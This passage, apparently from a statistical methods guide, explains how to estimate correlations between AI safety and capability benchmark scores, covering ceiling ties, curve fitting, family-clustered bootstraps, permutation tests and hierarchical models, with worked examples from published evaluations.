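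Spearman's ρ handles ties by giving tied models the average of the ranks they occupy, so 11 models sharing the top 11 places would each rank 6th. If t of n models tie at the ceiling and everything else matches the order of capability perfectly, the correlation is

ρ = √(1 − (t³ − t)/(n³ − n))

With 11 of 22 models tied, the maximum Spearman correlation is 0.94, so even a tie among half the models barely limits the coefficient. But the analyst can't tell how safety varies among the 11 best models, which may be the ones that matter most. With 21 of 22 tied, the maximum falls to 0.36. The shortcut formula based on squared rank differences would give 0.57 because it assumes no ties. Analysts should instead calculate the Pearson correlation of the averaged ranks. Breaking ties by spreadsheet order is worse than using the shortcut formula, because it would create a false correlation if the spreadsheet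 were sorted by capability.

Capability benchmarks have ceilings too. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, meaning that noise could largely account for the differences between the top five models. If the strongest models' capability scores bunch together, a steady rise in safety will look like a sudden jump at the top of the capability scale.

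The figure of 29 depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by its standard error to get R, and define saturation as e^(−R²). In the standard error, they replace the number of questions with its square root so that very large benchmarks do not dominate. On a test of 2,500 questions with top scores from 89% to 92%, this gives a saturation of 0.77, which counts as high. Using the actual number of questions would give almost zero. Across the 60 benchmarks, the two versions produced similar rankings (a correlation of 0.92) but put only 18% of benchmarks in the same category. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower saturation for the same gap when a test has more questions.

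### Adding a logistic curve to a model of capabilities

The most detailed comparison of straight and S-shaped relations uses capability tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 BBH tasks. Factor analysis treats each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved abilities plus an error specific to that task. Kearns compared four versions of a five-factor analysis, which differed in whether model size influenced the factors and whether the relations between factors and scores were straight or logistic (S-shaped).

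For the logistic versions, Kearns transformed each score B before the analysis, using

log[(B − c) / (1 − B)]

where c is the score expected from guessing. This stretches the scores near the floor and the ceiling, which turns a logistic curve into a straight line. The table gives RMSEA, a measure of misfit. By the conventions that Kearns cites, 0.10 is acceptable and 0.06 is excellent.

| Relation between factors and scores | Without model size | With model size |
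|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| Logistic | 0.062 | 0.068 |

The logistic versions fit better, but Kearns notes that they cannot be tested directly against the others because the transformation changes the data. Adding model size made the raw fit slightly worse but improved two measures that penalize unnecessary parameters.

In the plain version, with straight lines and no model size, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. In the full version, with logistic curves and model size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The logistic version without model size gave almost the same division, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with little contribution from model size. Kearns concludes instead that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for model size.

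Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out each task in turn and estimating the models' abilities from the other 18. The lowest-scoring 80% of models were then used to predict the scores of the top 20%. The mean squared error was 1.156 for the full version, 1.473 for a method based on principal components and 3.561 for model size alone. The difference between the first two was not significant (p = 0.637). Kearns's test did not account for both methods predicting the same tasks, but a paired test on the published errors is also not significant (p ≈ 0.18). One task, about working out when someone was free during the day, accounts for about 70% of the difference.

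The study includes no safety benchmarks, so it doesn't show that safety scores follow logistic curves. The full version of its method also estimates 129 parameters, which is too many for a small panel of models.

### Choosing a curve for a few dozen models

The simplest option is to convert both scores to ranks. In the logistic example, this makes every adjusted score exactly zero. With real data the correction is incomplete, because noise shuffles the ranks of models near a ceiling and reintroduces some of the curve. Ranks also discard the size of differences, so a developer cannot use an adjusted rank to work out how many points safer a model is. Converting to ranks does not help with a U-shaped relation either.

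The choice of correlation applied to the ranks can also affect the results. Wang and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations between the residuals of the ranks and found +0.41 between R-Judge specificity and misalignment safety, and +0.47 between InjecAgent and misalignment safety. Pearson correlations between the same residuals were +0.49 and +0.41, which reversed their order. The correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety barely changed, from +0.75 to +0.74.

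A logit transformation, log[p/(1 − p)], keeps the size of differences and straightens a logistic curve exactly, but it is infinite at 0% and 100%, so analysts often add half a success and half a failure to each model's counts. A model that refuses 50 of 50 requests then gets 4.6, but one that refuses 500 of 500 gets 6.9, so a perfect model's value depends on the length of the test. The transformation also magnifies small differences near the ceiling. Going from 49 to 50 refusals out of 50 changes the logit about 14 times as much as going from 25 to 26. Fitting the logistic curve directly to the counts avoids both problems, as long as the analyst allows for real differences between equally capable models.

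Splines, which join several short curves smoothly, can follow almost any shape, but they need more parameters. If safety is unrelated to capability, a curve with k parameters fitted to n models will still appear to explain (k − 1)/(n − 1) of the variance on average. Its mean squared error will average (1 − k/n) times the true noise variance on the models used to fit it, and (1 + k/n) times that variance on new models with the same capabilities.

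| Curve fitted to 26 models | Parameters | Variance "explained" by chance | Error on the same models | Error on new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 4% | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Quadratic (one bend) | 3 | 8% | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Cubic spline with three joins | 7 | 24% | 0.73 | 1.27 |
| The same spline, plus a baseline for each of eight developers | 14 | 52% | 0.46 | 1.54 |

The most flexible curve would appear to explain half the variance in pure noise. It would also shrink the capability-adjusted scores, because a curve that passes close to every model's score makes each model look about as safe as its capability predicts. A logistic curve with its floor and ceiling fixed in advance has only two parameters, as many as a straight line, so it is a good default for percentage scores. It will be wrong if safety levels off below the fixed ceiling, say at 80%, and estimating the floor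 and ceiling from the data raises the number of parameters to four.

Adding a quadratic term is a simple way to test for a bend. But with 26 independent models, the chance of detecting a bend reaches 80% only if it explains at least about 29% of the variance left unexplained by a straight line. A significant quadratic term also does not prove that the relation is U-shaped, because a curve that flattens near a ceiling can produce one too.

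Splitting the panel into weaker and stronger models tests for a reversal more directly, but each half has only 13 models and a narrower range of capability. To differ significantly, the two correlations would have to be about +0.4 and −0.4, or further apart. Even that gap would not be enough if the analyst chose the dividing point after looking at the data.

### Comparing curves on families left out

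Cross-validation tests a curve on models that were not used to fit it. Leaving out one model at a time is too easy a test when seven others from its family remain, so it is fairer to leave out a whole family. In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) used this kind of test on curves that predict benchmark scores from model size and training data. They treated base and chat versions as separate families, but never fitted the curve on one version and tested it on the other.

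Their main test still included the smallest model of each family it predicted, because each family had its own baseline. They call this dependence the method's main limitation. In some versions, they replaced the logistic curve with a neural network that could learn any rising curve, but they warn that it may fail on models very different from those used to fit it.

For a panel like that of Ren and colleagues, leaving out each of the eight developers in turn can reveal a curve that predicts badly. Leaving out Alibaba removes the weakest model, so the curve has to extend beyond the remaining data to predict that model's score. A spline with too many parameters could miss by a wide margin.

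Choosing between a straight line and a logistic curve is much harder. In the example above, the logistic curve's mean squared error is lower by about 0.006. If equally capable models differ in safety with a standard deviation of 20 points, this difference is about one standard error in a panel of 26 models, even if the analyst knows both curves exactly. Detecting it reliably would take about 200 independent models.

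Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, identify three situations in which these comparisons are unreliable: the competing statistical models make similar predictions, the data contain outliers that neither describes, or there are few observations. All three can easily occur in a small panel of AI models. They also note that the usual standard error for the difference in predictive performance is often too small, which makes a narrow win for one curve even weaker evidence. When a line and a logistic curve predict about equally well, analysts can report the adjusted safety scores from both. An AI model that is safer than expected under one curve and less safe than expected under the other is not clearly safer than its capability would predict.

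## Bootstraps and other resampling remedies

Formulas for the uncertainty of a correlation rely on assumptions, such as how similar related models are. Resampling methods such as the bootstrap require fewer assumptions. Analysts repeat the whole calculation, including any adjustment for capability, on each resampled dataset, and the estimated uncertainty depends on what they resample.

### Redrawing questions, models and families

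| What analysts redraw | Uncertainty it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Which questions the test contains | Which models are in the panel |
| Single models | Which models are in the panel, if they are unrelated | Similarity within families |
| Whole families | Which families are in the panel, and what their models share | Quirks of the questions that affect every family |
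| Families, then models, then questions | All three choices, with some noise counted twice | Differences between runs of the same test |

To redraw questions, analysts keep every model, draw with replacement as many questions as the test contains, and rescore all the models on the same set. When Wang and colleagues did this for AgentHarm's 44 tasks, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.97 on average. A model in the safest quarter stayed there in 79% of draws. For the jailbreak test, they redrew each request together with its three templates, because a model's answers to versions of the same request are related.

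The model bootstrap resamples individual models and leaves their scores unchanged. Those scores already include question noise, so the method also accounts for the part of that noise that is unrelated between models. But it treats the eight sizes of Qwen1.5 as eight independent observations.

The family bootstrap, or cluster bootstrap, draws developers instead and includes all the models of each one. If Alibaba comes up twice, all eight of its models count twice. The earlier example of three developers with three models each is small enough to work through completely. More capable models were less safe within every developer, but the overall correlation was +0.80. Three draws from three developers can give ten different combinations:

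| Developers in the draw | Share of draws | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One developer three times | 11% | −1.00 |
| A and B, or B and C | 44% | +0.50 |
| A, B and C | 22% | +0.80 |
| A and C | 22% | +0.85 |

The middle 95% of the redrawn correlations runs from −1.00 to +0.85, but none falls between −1.00 and +0.50. Three families are far too few for a useful interval. Plotting the redrawn correlations is also a good check on larger panels, because separate peaks usually mean that one or two families determine the result.

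A nested bootstrap redraws developers, then models within each of those developers, then questions. Every model should get the same redrawn questions, since they all took the same test. This method usually overstates the uncertainty, because the differences between developers' observed scores already include noise from their models and questions, and redrawing at the lower levels adds that noise again. For an average over unrelated models, redrawing the questions as well increases the variance by a fraction of about 1 − R, where R is the score's reliability. The increase is 4% for a reliability of 0.96 and 50% for a reliability of 0.50. Redrawing whole developers is therefore a better default, with a separate check on the questions.

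### The family bootstrap with eight developers

For Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models, each bootstrap draw consists of eight developers chosen with replacement, so there are 6,435 distinct combinations. A computer can calculate the correlation for all of them and weight each by its probability, which removes the randomness that comes from sampling the draws.

The draws differ greatly from the original panel:

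- Alibaba, the largest developer, is absent from (7/8)⁸ ≈ 34% of them.
- Alibaba and Meta, which together made half the models, are both absent from 10%.
- Alibaba appears at least three times in 7%, contributing 24 or more models.
- All eight developers appear in only 0.24%, and the average draw contains about five.

The number of models in a draw can be anything from 8 to 64, though it is usually between 20 and 32.

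Bootstrap intervals from so few developers tend to be too narrow. Suppose each of the eight developers contributed one equally precise, normally distributed number, and an analyst wanted a 95% interval for the average. The bootstrap standard error would be √(7/8) ≈ 0.94 times the usual one, and the interval would extend about 1.96 bootstrap standard errors in each direction, or 1.83 usual standard errors. It should extend 2.36 usual standard errors, because eight numbers give only a rough idea of how much developers vary. The interval would therefore miss the true value about 11% of the time instead of 5%, even in this ideal case.

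Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, found a similar problem in regressions with few clusters (groups such as families). Standard methods can give too many false positives when there are five to thirty clusters. In their simulations, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate had a rate of about 10%, and better bootstraps brought it back to about 5%. These bootstraps divide each redrawn estimate by its own standard error and use the spread of the resulting ratios, instead of 1.96, to set the significance cutoff.

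Families of very different sizes make the problem worse. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) describes simulations in which one cluster held half the observations. A common test at the 5% level gave false positives nearly 50% of the time, even with 201 clusters. Alibaba has a smaller share of the chat models, 31%, but the panel has only eight developers.

For regression, *Cluster-Robust Inference* recommends either the wild cluster bootstrap, described below, or a jackknife. The jackknife turns the results of leaving out one family at a time into a standard error. With G families, a full-panel estimate r and an estimate r₍g₎ without family g,

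standard error = √( (G − 1)/G × Σ(r₍g₎ − r)² )

Wang and colleagues published the numbers needed to compute a jackknife interval for their most stable finding, that capability's correlation with task success exceeded its correlation with misalignment safety by 1.00. The jackknife standard error is 0.24, and the correct multiplier for nine developers is 2.31, so the interval runs from 0.45 to 1.55. Their developer bootstrap gave a narrower interval, from 0.59 to 1.49. Both intervals exclude zero, but for a weaker finding the wider one might include it.

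Analysts also have to decide whether to group models by developer or by base model. *Cluster-Robust Inference* describes a cautious rule of using whichever grouping gives the largest standard error. Grouping too narrowly can produce many false positives, while overly broad groups waste information and leave fewer groups to resample.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap avoids draws in which large developers disappear. It keeps all the models and their capability scores, and creates artificial safety scores that have no real relation to capability. To test whether safety changes with capability, the analyst takes these steps:

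1. Subtract the average safety score from each model's score. What remains is the model's residual if capability has no effect.
2. Toss a coin for each developer. On heads, keep the residuals of all its models, and on tails, reverse all their signs.
3. Add the average back to get artificial safety scores, fit a line to them, and divide its slope by a standard error that allows for families.
4. Repeat for every pattern of heads and tails. The p-value is the share of patterns whose ratio is at least as far from zero as the real one.

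The signs for related models always change together, which preserves the dependence between them. To get a confidence interval rather than a p-value, the analyst repeats the test for other assumed slopes and keeps the ones it does not reject.

Eight developers give 2⁸ = 256 possible sign patterns. Reversing every sign gives the same ratio with the opposite sign, so a two-sided test has at most 128 different results. The real data account for one of these, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/128, or about 0.008. With five developers, it is 1/16, or about 0.06, so no result could be significant at the 5% level.

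If the analyst counts only patterns with a ratio strictly larger than the real one, the smallest possible p-value drops to zero. Webb (2014), in *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors*, describes p-values with this ambiguity as not point identified. Instead of flipping a coin, his six-point version multiplies each developer's residuals by ±√0.5, ±1 or ±√1.5, each equally likely. With eight developers, this gives 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, patterns.

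Researchers disagree about how many clusters the method needs. Cameron and colleagues got good results with as few as five, but Webb found that existing bootstraps, including this one, performed poorly with fewer than eleven. These results may differ partly because of how similar the simulated clusters were. *Cluster-Robust Inference* notes that the method can be exact with a few large clusters if their explanatory variables have similar distributions and the dependence within each cluster is limited. Data on AI models rarely meet these conditions, since some developers release one model and others release eight.

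The wild cluster bootstrap fails most clearly when only one or two families have the feature under study. If a single developer made all the closed models in a panel, for example, the test would almost never find a significant difference between open and closed models, however large the difference was. A large real difference makes that developer's residuals large too, so flipping their signs produces artificial differences that are just as extreme. This failure is less likely when testing the slope on capability, because capability varies within most families. But one developer with an unusually wide range of models could still have too much influence.

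The wild cluster bootstrap also tests a slope rather than a Spearman correlation. Analysts can convert both scores to ranks before fitting the line, though the artificial scores that the bootstrap generates will no longer be ranks. MacKinnon (2026), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, concludes that no method is reliable in every case, so agreement between several methods is more reassuring than a significant result from one.

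### Permutation tests

A permutation test also creates data with no relation between two scores, but does so by randomly shuffling one of the scores among the models. The analyst recalculates the correlation after each of thousands of shuffles. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one.

A permutation test, which shuffles safety scores among the models, gives an exact p-value even in a tiny panel if every assignment of scores to models was equally likely to begin with. Related models violate that condition. Each shuffle scatters one company's safety scores among other companies' models, so the shuffled panels behave like panels of unrelated models. Chance correlations are usually weaker in those panels than among real model families, so the p-value comes out too small.

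A permutation test can keep each developer's models together by swapping whole sets of scores between developers, but only if those developers have the same number of models. Among the 26 chat models, two developers have three models each and three have two each, which allows 2 × 6 = 12 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or about 0.08. Alibaba's and Meta's models, half the panel, would always keep their own scores. Shuffling scores within each developer allows more than a billion arrangements, but it only tests whether safety and capability are related within developers.

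Wang and colleagues estimated how much of the capability-adjusted variation in safety the developer accounted for. They report the shares as descriptions of their panel, without p-values. They decline to shuffle the developers' names among the models to see how often such a large share arises by chance, because the names are not interchangeable. Models from one company may also share a base model, a release period and a range of ability, so the observed share could be larger than most of the shuffled ones even if companies' safety practices made no difference.

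### AgentHarm and jailbreak safety

Wang and colleagues' capability-adjusted correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm safety and jailbreak safety shows how much the choice of method matters. They report three measures of how certain it is:

| Method | Models | Developers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling single models | 19 | 8 | p = 0.0005 |
| Redrawing developers | 19 | 8 | +0.17 to +0.97 |
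| Redrawing developers, with two missing models given safety scores of 0.90 | 21 | 9 | −0.22 to +0.90 |

The p-value comes from shuffling the capability-adjusted jailbreak ranks 99,999 times. Only about 50 shuffles gave a correlation as strong as the real one. That would be very strong evidence if the 19 models were unrelated, but OpenAI made six of them, and Meta and Mistral made three each. If the 19 models provided only as much information as 12 independent ones, a standard test of the same correlation would give p ≈ 0.01. If they provided only as much as eight, it would give p ≈ 0.07.

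Resampling developers allows for the dependence between models from the same developer. The formula for independent models would give an interval of about +0.34 to +0.90, and resampling developers halves the lower end. The resulting interval still excludes zero, though probably by less than it seems to, because intervals based on eight developers tend to be too narrow.

Wang and colleagues also report the share of developer draws that gave a negative correlation, which is 0.018 after doubling to cover both directions. They call this figure descriptive and don't treat it as a test, although it resembles a p-value. A p-value measures how often unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least as strong as +0.72. The bootstrap draws come from data in which the scores are related, so their correlations cluster around +0.72. The doubled share would match a p-value only if the draws kept the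 same shape and spread when centered on zero, but correlations vary more around zero than near their limit of +1.

The comparison was also one of nine between a safety benchmark and an outside measure. Wang and colleagues developed the nine in sequence, after seeing earlier results. A Bonferroni correction for nine tests would raise a p-value of 0.0005 to about 0.005 and one of 0.018 to about 0.16. Wang and colleagues do not claim significance across the whole set.

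The last interval is calculated with Command-R and Qwen 2.5 7B included, the two models without a usable AgentHarm result. Assigning both a safety score of 0.90 ranks them above every other model and lowers the correlation to its minimum of +0.46. Command-R also adds a ninth developer, Cohere, and is its only model. Command-R is missing from about a third of the draws and appears at least twice in about a quarter, so its invented score adds a lot of variation.

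The interval from −0.22 to +0.90 is therefore a pessimistic case rather than a better estimate. It is plausible, because a model that struggles with the tools could easily score 0.90 by failing at the harmful tasks. The evidence for a positive correlation is fairly strong for models that can complete the test, but weaker for models in general.

### Removing near-duplicates

Some researchers remove closely related models before their analysis. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for mislabeled questions using a method that estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. To get a varied panel, they compared which questions each pair of models got right and wrong. They excluded pairs whose results correlated at 0.8 or more, which left 114 models and a highest correlation of 0.78.

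Removing one model from each pair whose results exceed a similarity cutoff, such as 0.80, requires no knowledge of how developers built the models, so it can catch related models with different names. But a pair at 0.78 is almost as similar and stays in the panel, and the remaining models are still not independent. Two strong models from unrelated companies can also have similar results because both fail only the hardest questions. Removing one of them from a small panel could narrow the panel's range of capability and discard a safety score quite different from the other model's.

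The result can also depend on which model of a pair the analyst keeps. The strictest form of pruning keeps one model per developer, and the 26 chat models allow 8 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 2,880 such panels. An analyst can calculate the correlation in every panel instead of choosing one. The average correlation gives every developer equal weight, and the spread shows how much the choice of models matters. The spread isn't a confidence interval, because all the panels contain the same eight developers.

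### Errors that every draw repeats

Resampling measures how much a result varies, but it doesn't remove bias. Redrawing questions increases the bias from noise, because it adds more noise to scores that are already noisy. In the earlier example, a true correlation of 0.60 appeared as 0.49 because the scores had reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.70. Redrawing the questions lowers the average correlation to about 0.42, so reporting the middle 95% of the redrawn correlations moves the interval further from the true value.

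Resampling also leaves confounding in place. If newer models in the panel are both more capable and more heavily trained for safety, the same will be true in almost any resample. In the earlier example, release date alone produced a correlation of 0.42 between capability and safety. A bootstrap would put an interval around 0.42, and adding more models of the same kind would narrow that interval without moving it towards zero.

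No resampling method can add a model family that is missing from the panel. The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* include none from OpenAI or Anthropic. On Wang and colleagues' test of jailbreak resistance, models from those two companies scored as high as 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.37 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.09 for Mistral Large. Bootstrapping a panel of open models would resample companies like DeepSeek and Mistral thousands of times but never include the developers whose models resisted jailbreaks best.

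## Hierarchical models of families and measurement error

A hierarchical model jointly estimates the noise in test scores and the resemblance between related AI models. It can therefore separate the correlation within families of AI models from the correlation between families while accounting for that noise. But it requires more assumptions, some of which analysts cannot check with so few AI models.

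### The equations

Suppose each AI model i takes a capability test and a safety test, both in several parts, such as repeated runs or groups of questions. The first layer describes its answers in part r:

- correct answers: Kᵢᵣ ~ Beta-binomial(n, pᵢ, κ_C), with log[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] = Cᵢ
- safe answers: Yᵢᵣ ~ Beta-binomial(m, qᵢ, κ_S), with log[qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ)] = Sᵢ

Here n and m are the numbers of questions in a part, and Cᵢ and Sᵢ are the model's true capability and true safety. In the second layer, these vary around the averages of the model's family j:

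(Cᵢ, Sᵢ) ~ Normal(family averages, standard deviations σ_C and σ_S, correlation ρ_within)

In the third, the family averages vary around a general mean:

(family averages) ~ Normal((μ_C, μ_S), standard deviations τ_C and τ_S, correlation ρ_between)

Each parameter also needs a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before we see the data. Combining the priors with the data gives the posterior distribution, and the middle 95% of it is a 95% credible interval. The priors below are reasonable starting points.

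| Parameter | Meaning | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| μ_C, μ_S | General mean of each score | Normal(0, 1.5), which puts 95% of the weight on average scores between 5% and 95% |
| τ_C, τ_S | How much family averages differ | Half-normal(1), which favors small values but allows large ones |
| σ_C, σ_S | How much models in one family differ | Half-normal(1) |
| ρ_between, ρ_within | The two correlations | Uniform from −1 to +1 |
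| κ_C, κ_S | How consistent a model is from one part of a test to the next | Log-normal with a median of 20 |

With test noise removed, the overall correlation is the same weighted mixture of these two correlations as before. The share of each score's variance between families is now τ²/(τ² + σ²). If all four standard deviations are equal, a correlation of 0.6 between families and zero within them gives an overall correlation of 0.3.

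A hierarchical model gives large families more weight than small ones, but not in proportion to their size, because the average of a family with n models has variance τ² + σ²/n, where τ² is the variance between families and σ² is the variance within them. If τ and σ are equal, Alibaba's eight chat models in the *Safetywashing* panel together get about 1.8 times the weight of Databricks's single model in the estimate of the overall mean.

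The parameter κ is included because results often vary more than they would if the answers were independent. It multiplies the variance of a count by 1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1), so with n = 50 questions per part and κ = 49, the variance nearly doubles. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, ICML 2026) added such a parameter to an analysis of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of tool use. The models' rankings barely changed (a correlation of at least 0.995), but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of finding software flaws, allowing for the extra variation also improved a measure of predictive accuracy by 155 points, with a standard error of 21.

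Leaving out κ, which represents extra noise in the scores, would make the tests look too precise. The equations would then treat some of the noise as real differences between related models, which would weaken the estimated correlation within families. But κ can only be estimated from repeated runs or separate parts of a test, because a single total per model can't distinguish extra noise from a real difference between models.

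### Partial pooling

The equations so far assume that safety changes with capability at the same rate in every family. Analysts can relax this by giving each family its own slope and assuming that the slopes vary around an average. The estimate for one family is then a compromise between its own data and that average. Its own slope gets the weight

w = (spread of slopes)² / ((spread of slopes)² + (standard error)²)

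Suppose slopes differ between families with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average slope is +0.5, and one family's own slope is −1 with a standard error of 0.6. The family's own slope gets a weight of w = 0.09/(0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2, so the partially pooled estimate is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.2. If the standard error were 0.2, the weight would be 0.69 and the estimate would be about −0.54.

The same method applies approximately to the correlations that Wang and colleagues published for six developers. For capability and jailbreak safety, a simple calculation gives an average correlation of +0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between developers.

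| Developer | Models | Own correlation | Weight | Partially pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.64 | 0.39 | +0.40 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.67 | 0.27 | +0.36 |
| Qwen | 5 | +0.80 | 0.27 | +0.39 |
| Google, Meta and Mistral (each) | 4 | −0.40 | 0.21 | +0.11 |

The estimates for three developers change sign because four models provide so little information about a correlation that the other developers' results dominate. This is sensible if the developers are similar, but six developers are too few to establish how similar they are. The estimated standard deviation between developers is 0.30, with a 95% interval from zero to above 1. A standard deviation of zero would make all six estimates +0.28, while a standard deviation of 1 would make the estimates for Google, Meta and Mistral about −0.26.

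When the data leave the spread so uncertain, the amount of pooling depends largely on the prior. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduced software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical models to test results. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated scores were 47% (44% to 49%) for coding and 84% (83% to 85%) for reasoning. A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two scores, and its interval includes both.

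That example used a half-normal(0.1) prior for the spread between areas. Each area had thousands of answers, so this tight prior does little harm to the two separate estimates, but it could erase real differences in a small panel of models. If the spread of slopes were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the weight of 0.2 in the earlier example would fall below 0.03.

Luettgau and colleagues also suggest treating two models as performing equally well if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe with little data, because a wide interval can easily contain a narrow one. An equivalence test with a stated limit on the difference between the models avoids the problem.

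*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability is useful when test runs are expensive, but a strong prior also makes estimates stable, even when they are wrong. The US standards agency NIST compared a related class of statistical models with simpler methods and found that the models gave similar accuracy estimates and more efficient estimates of uncertainty, but required more assumptions.

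### Applications with families

In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) used exam questions in 91 languages to test whether larger open models have a smaller performance gap between questions in the original language and the same questions in English. Their regression gives each model family its own baseline and its own slope for model size, and gives each language and question its own baseline. They fitted it to questions whose answers do not depend on the region.

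Larger models did better, with a slope of 0.43 per unit of log size (0.14 to 0.73). The evidence that the language gap narrows with size was weak (0.08, −0.21 to 0.45). Slopes for individual families ranged from 0.08 for Apertus to 0.57 for Gemma, and four of the six families had only two models.

The regression has no term for an individual model, so it attributes any difference between the two Apertus models to their size. With thousands of questions per model, the slope between two models looks very precise, and partial pooling barely changes it. The second layer of the equations above would prevent this by letting models in the same family differ for reasons other than size.

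In *Computational Typology*, the linguist Gerhard Jäger estimated separate correlations within and between language families for two pairs of features. He used the second and third layers above, with uniform priors on both correlations.

| Features | Languages | Ignoring families | Between families | Within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes and prepositions | 422 | 0.79 (0.57 to 0.99) | 0.71 (0.49 to 0.86) | 0.50 (−0.67 to 0.98) |
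| Number of speakers and number of distinct sounds | 1,182 | 0.39 (0.34 to 0.44) | 0.58 (0.41 to 0.73) | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) |

The log Bayes factor in favor of including language families was about 170 for the first pair and about 619 for the second. A value of 170 means the data were e¹⁷⁰ times more probable under the hierarchical model. Both figures are overwhelming evidence that related languages resemble each other, but they do not measure how well the data determine either correlation.

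The second pair is the more useful warning for AI researchers. Its correlation is 0.39, with a narrow interval, when families are ignored, but close to zero within families. Jäger concludes that a common cause, probably connected to geography and history, produced the correlation across families. Safety and capability scores could be correlated in the same way if some companies were better at both. But Jäger had more than a thousand languages to separate the correlation within families from the one across them, far more than the few dozen models in AI comparisons.

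### Error in the capability scale

Another option is to estimate capability first and then use the estimates in a second analysis. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) did this to measure how fast the price of a given level of AI capability fell between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu estimated the capability of 782 models from 4,605 benchmark scores. The standard errors of these estimates varied widely, from 0.03 to 3.34, and Zhu compared three ways of handling this error.

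| Treatment of capability | Effect of capability on log price | Annual fall in log price |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from each model's plausible range | 0.56 | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) |
| Regression calibration | 0.82 | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 1.00 | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) |

These rates correspond to annual price falls of about 40%, 53% and 59%. Zhu writes that the correct treatment for these data is unknown.

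The random draws give the smallest effect because Zhu generated them from the benchmark scores alone, so they contain noise unrelated to price, which weakens the relation. Correlating safety with capability scores drawn this way would introduce the same bias. The joint equations avoid it because they also use the safety answers to estimate each model's capability.

Regression calibration pulls each estimate toward the average for models released at the same time, using the same kind of weight as partial pooling. Noise in a predictor shrinks the estimated effect toward zero, so this correction would normally strengthen the effect if the errors met its assumptions. Here the effect fell from 1.00 to 0.82, so at least one assumption probably fails.

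The choice of benchmarks mattered as much as the treatment of error. When Zhu removed six benchmarks with signs of contamination, the models' ranking barely changed (correlation 0.998). But with the estimates treated as exact, the annual fall shrank from 0.89 to 0.38 because the distances between models had changed. A hierarchical model uses those distances, unlike a Spearman correlation, so its slopes and adjusted scores could change a lot.

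### No published application to safety and capability

Nobody appears to have published a joint model of this kind for safety and capability scores. Wang and colleagues have suitable data, but they calculated each developer's correlation separately. Other researchers have fitted the first layer, which links answers to true scores, to safety tests.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the idea that each model has a single true safety score. It analyzed eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' estimated scores, while three factors explained 77%. Two of the three, strictness in refusing requests and truthfulness, were almost uncorrelated (0.01). A joint statistical model should therefore estimate a separate correlation with capability for each kind of safety, which requires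 more parameters.

A single benchmark can measure several traits. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether a single tendency to refuse explains 81 models' results on HarmBench. Separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text predicted unseen results better than the best single-trait version, with an average error (log-loss) of 0.258 against 0.322. They also compared developers, but decided against estimating separate question difficulties for each one. They had 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, far more than most panels have per developer, and considered it an open question whether that was enough.

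Priors help when there are many questions and few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and picked the 25 AdvBench questions that best separated the models in one half. In the other half, those questions kept only 28% of their estimated power to separate models, compared with 68% when the priors discouraged extreme values. Standard software without priors can also fail to produce an answer, as *DEPART* (2026) reports for sparse data on models, benchmarks and languages.

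### A similarity matrix in place of family labels

In the joint equations, a relatedness value for each pair of models can replace the family labels. If Kᵢₖ is the value for models i and k, analysts assume that

covariance of Cᵢ and Cₖ = σ_C² × Kᵢₖ

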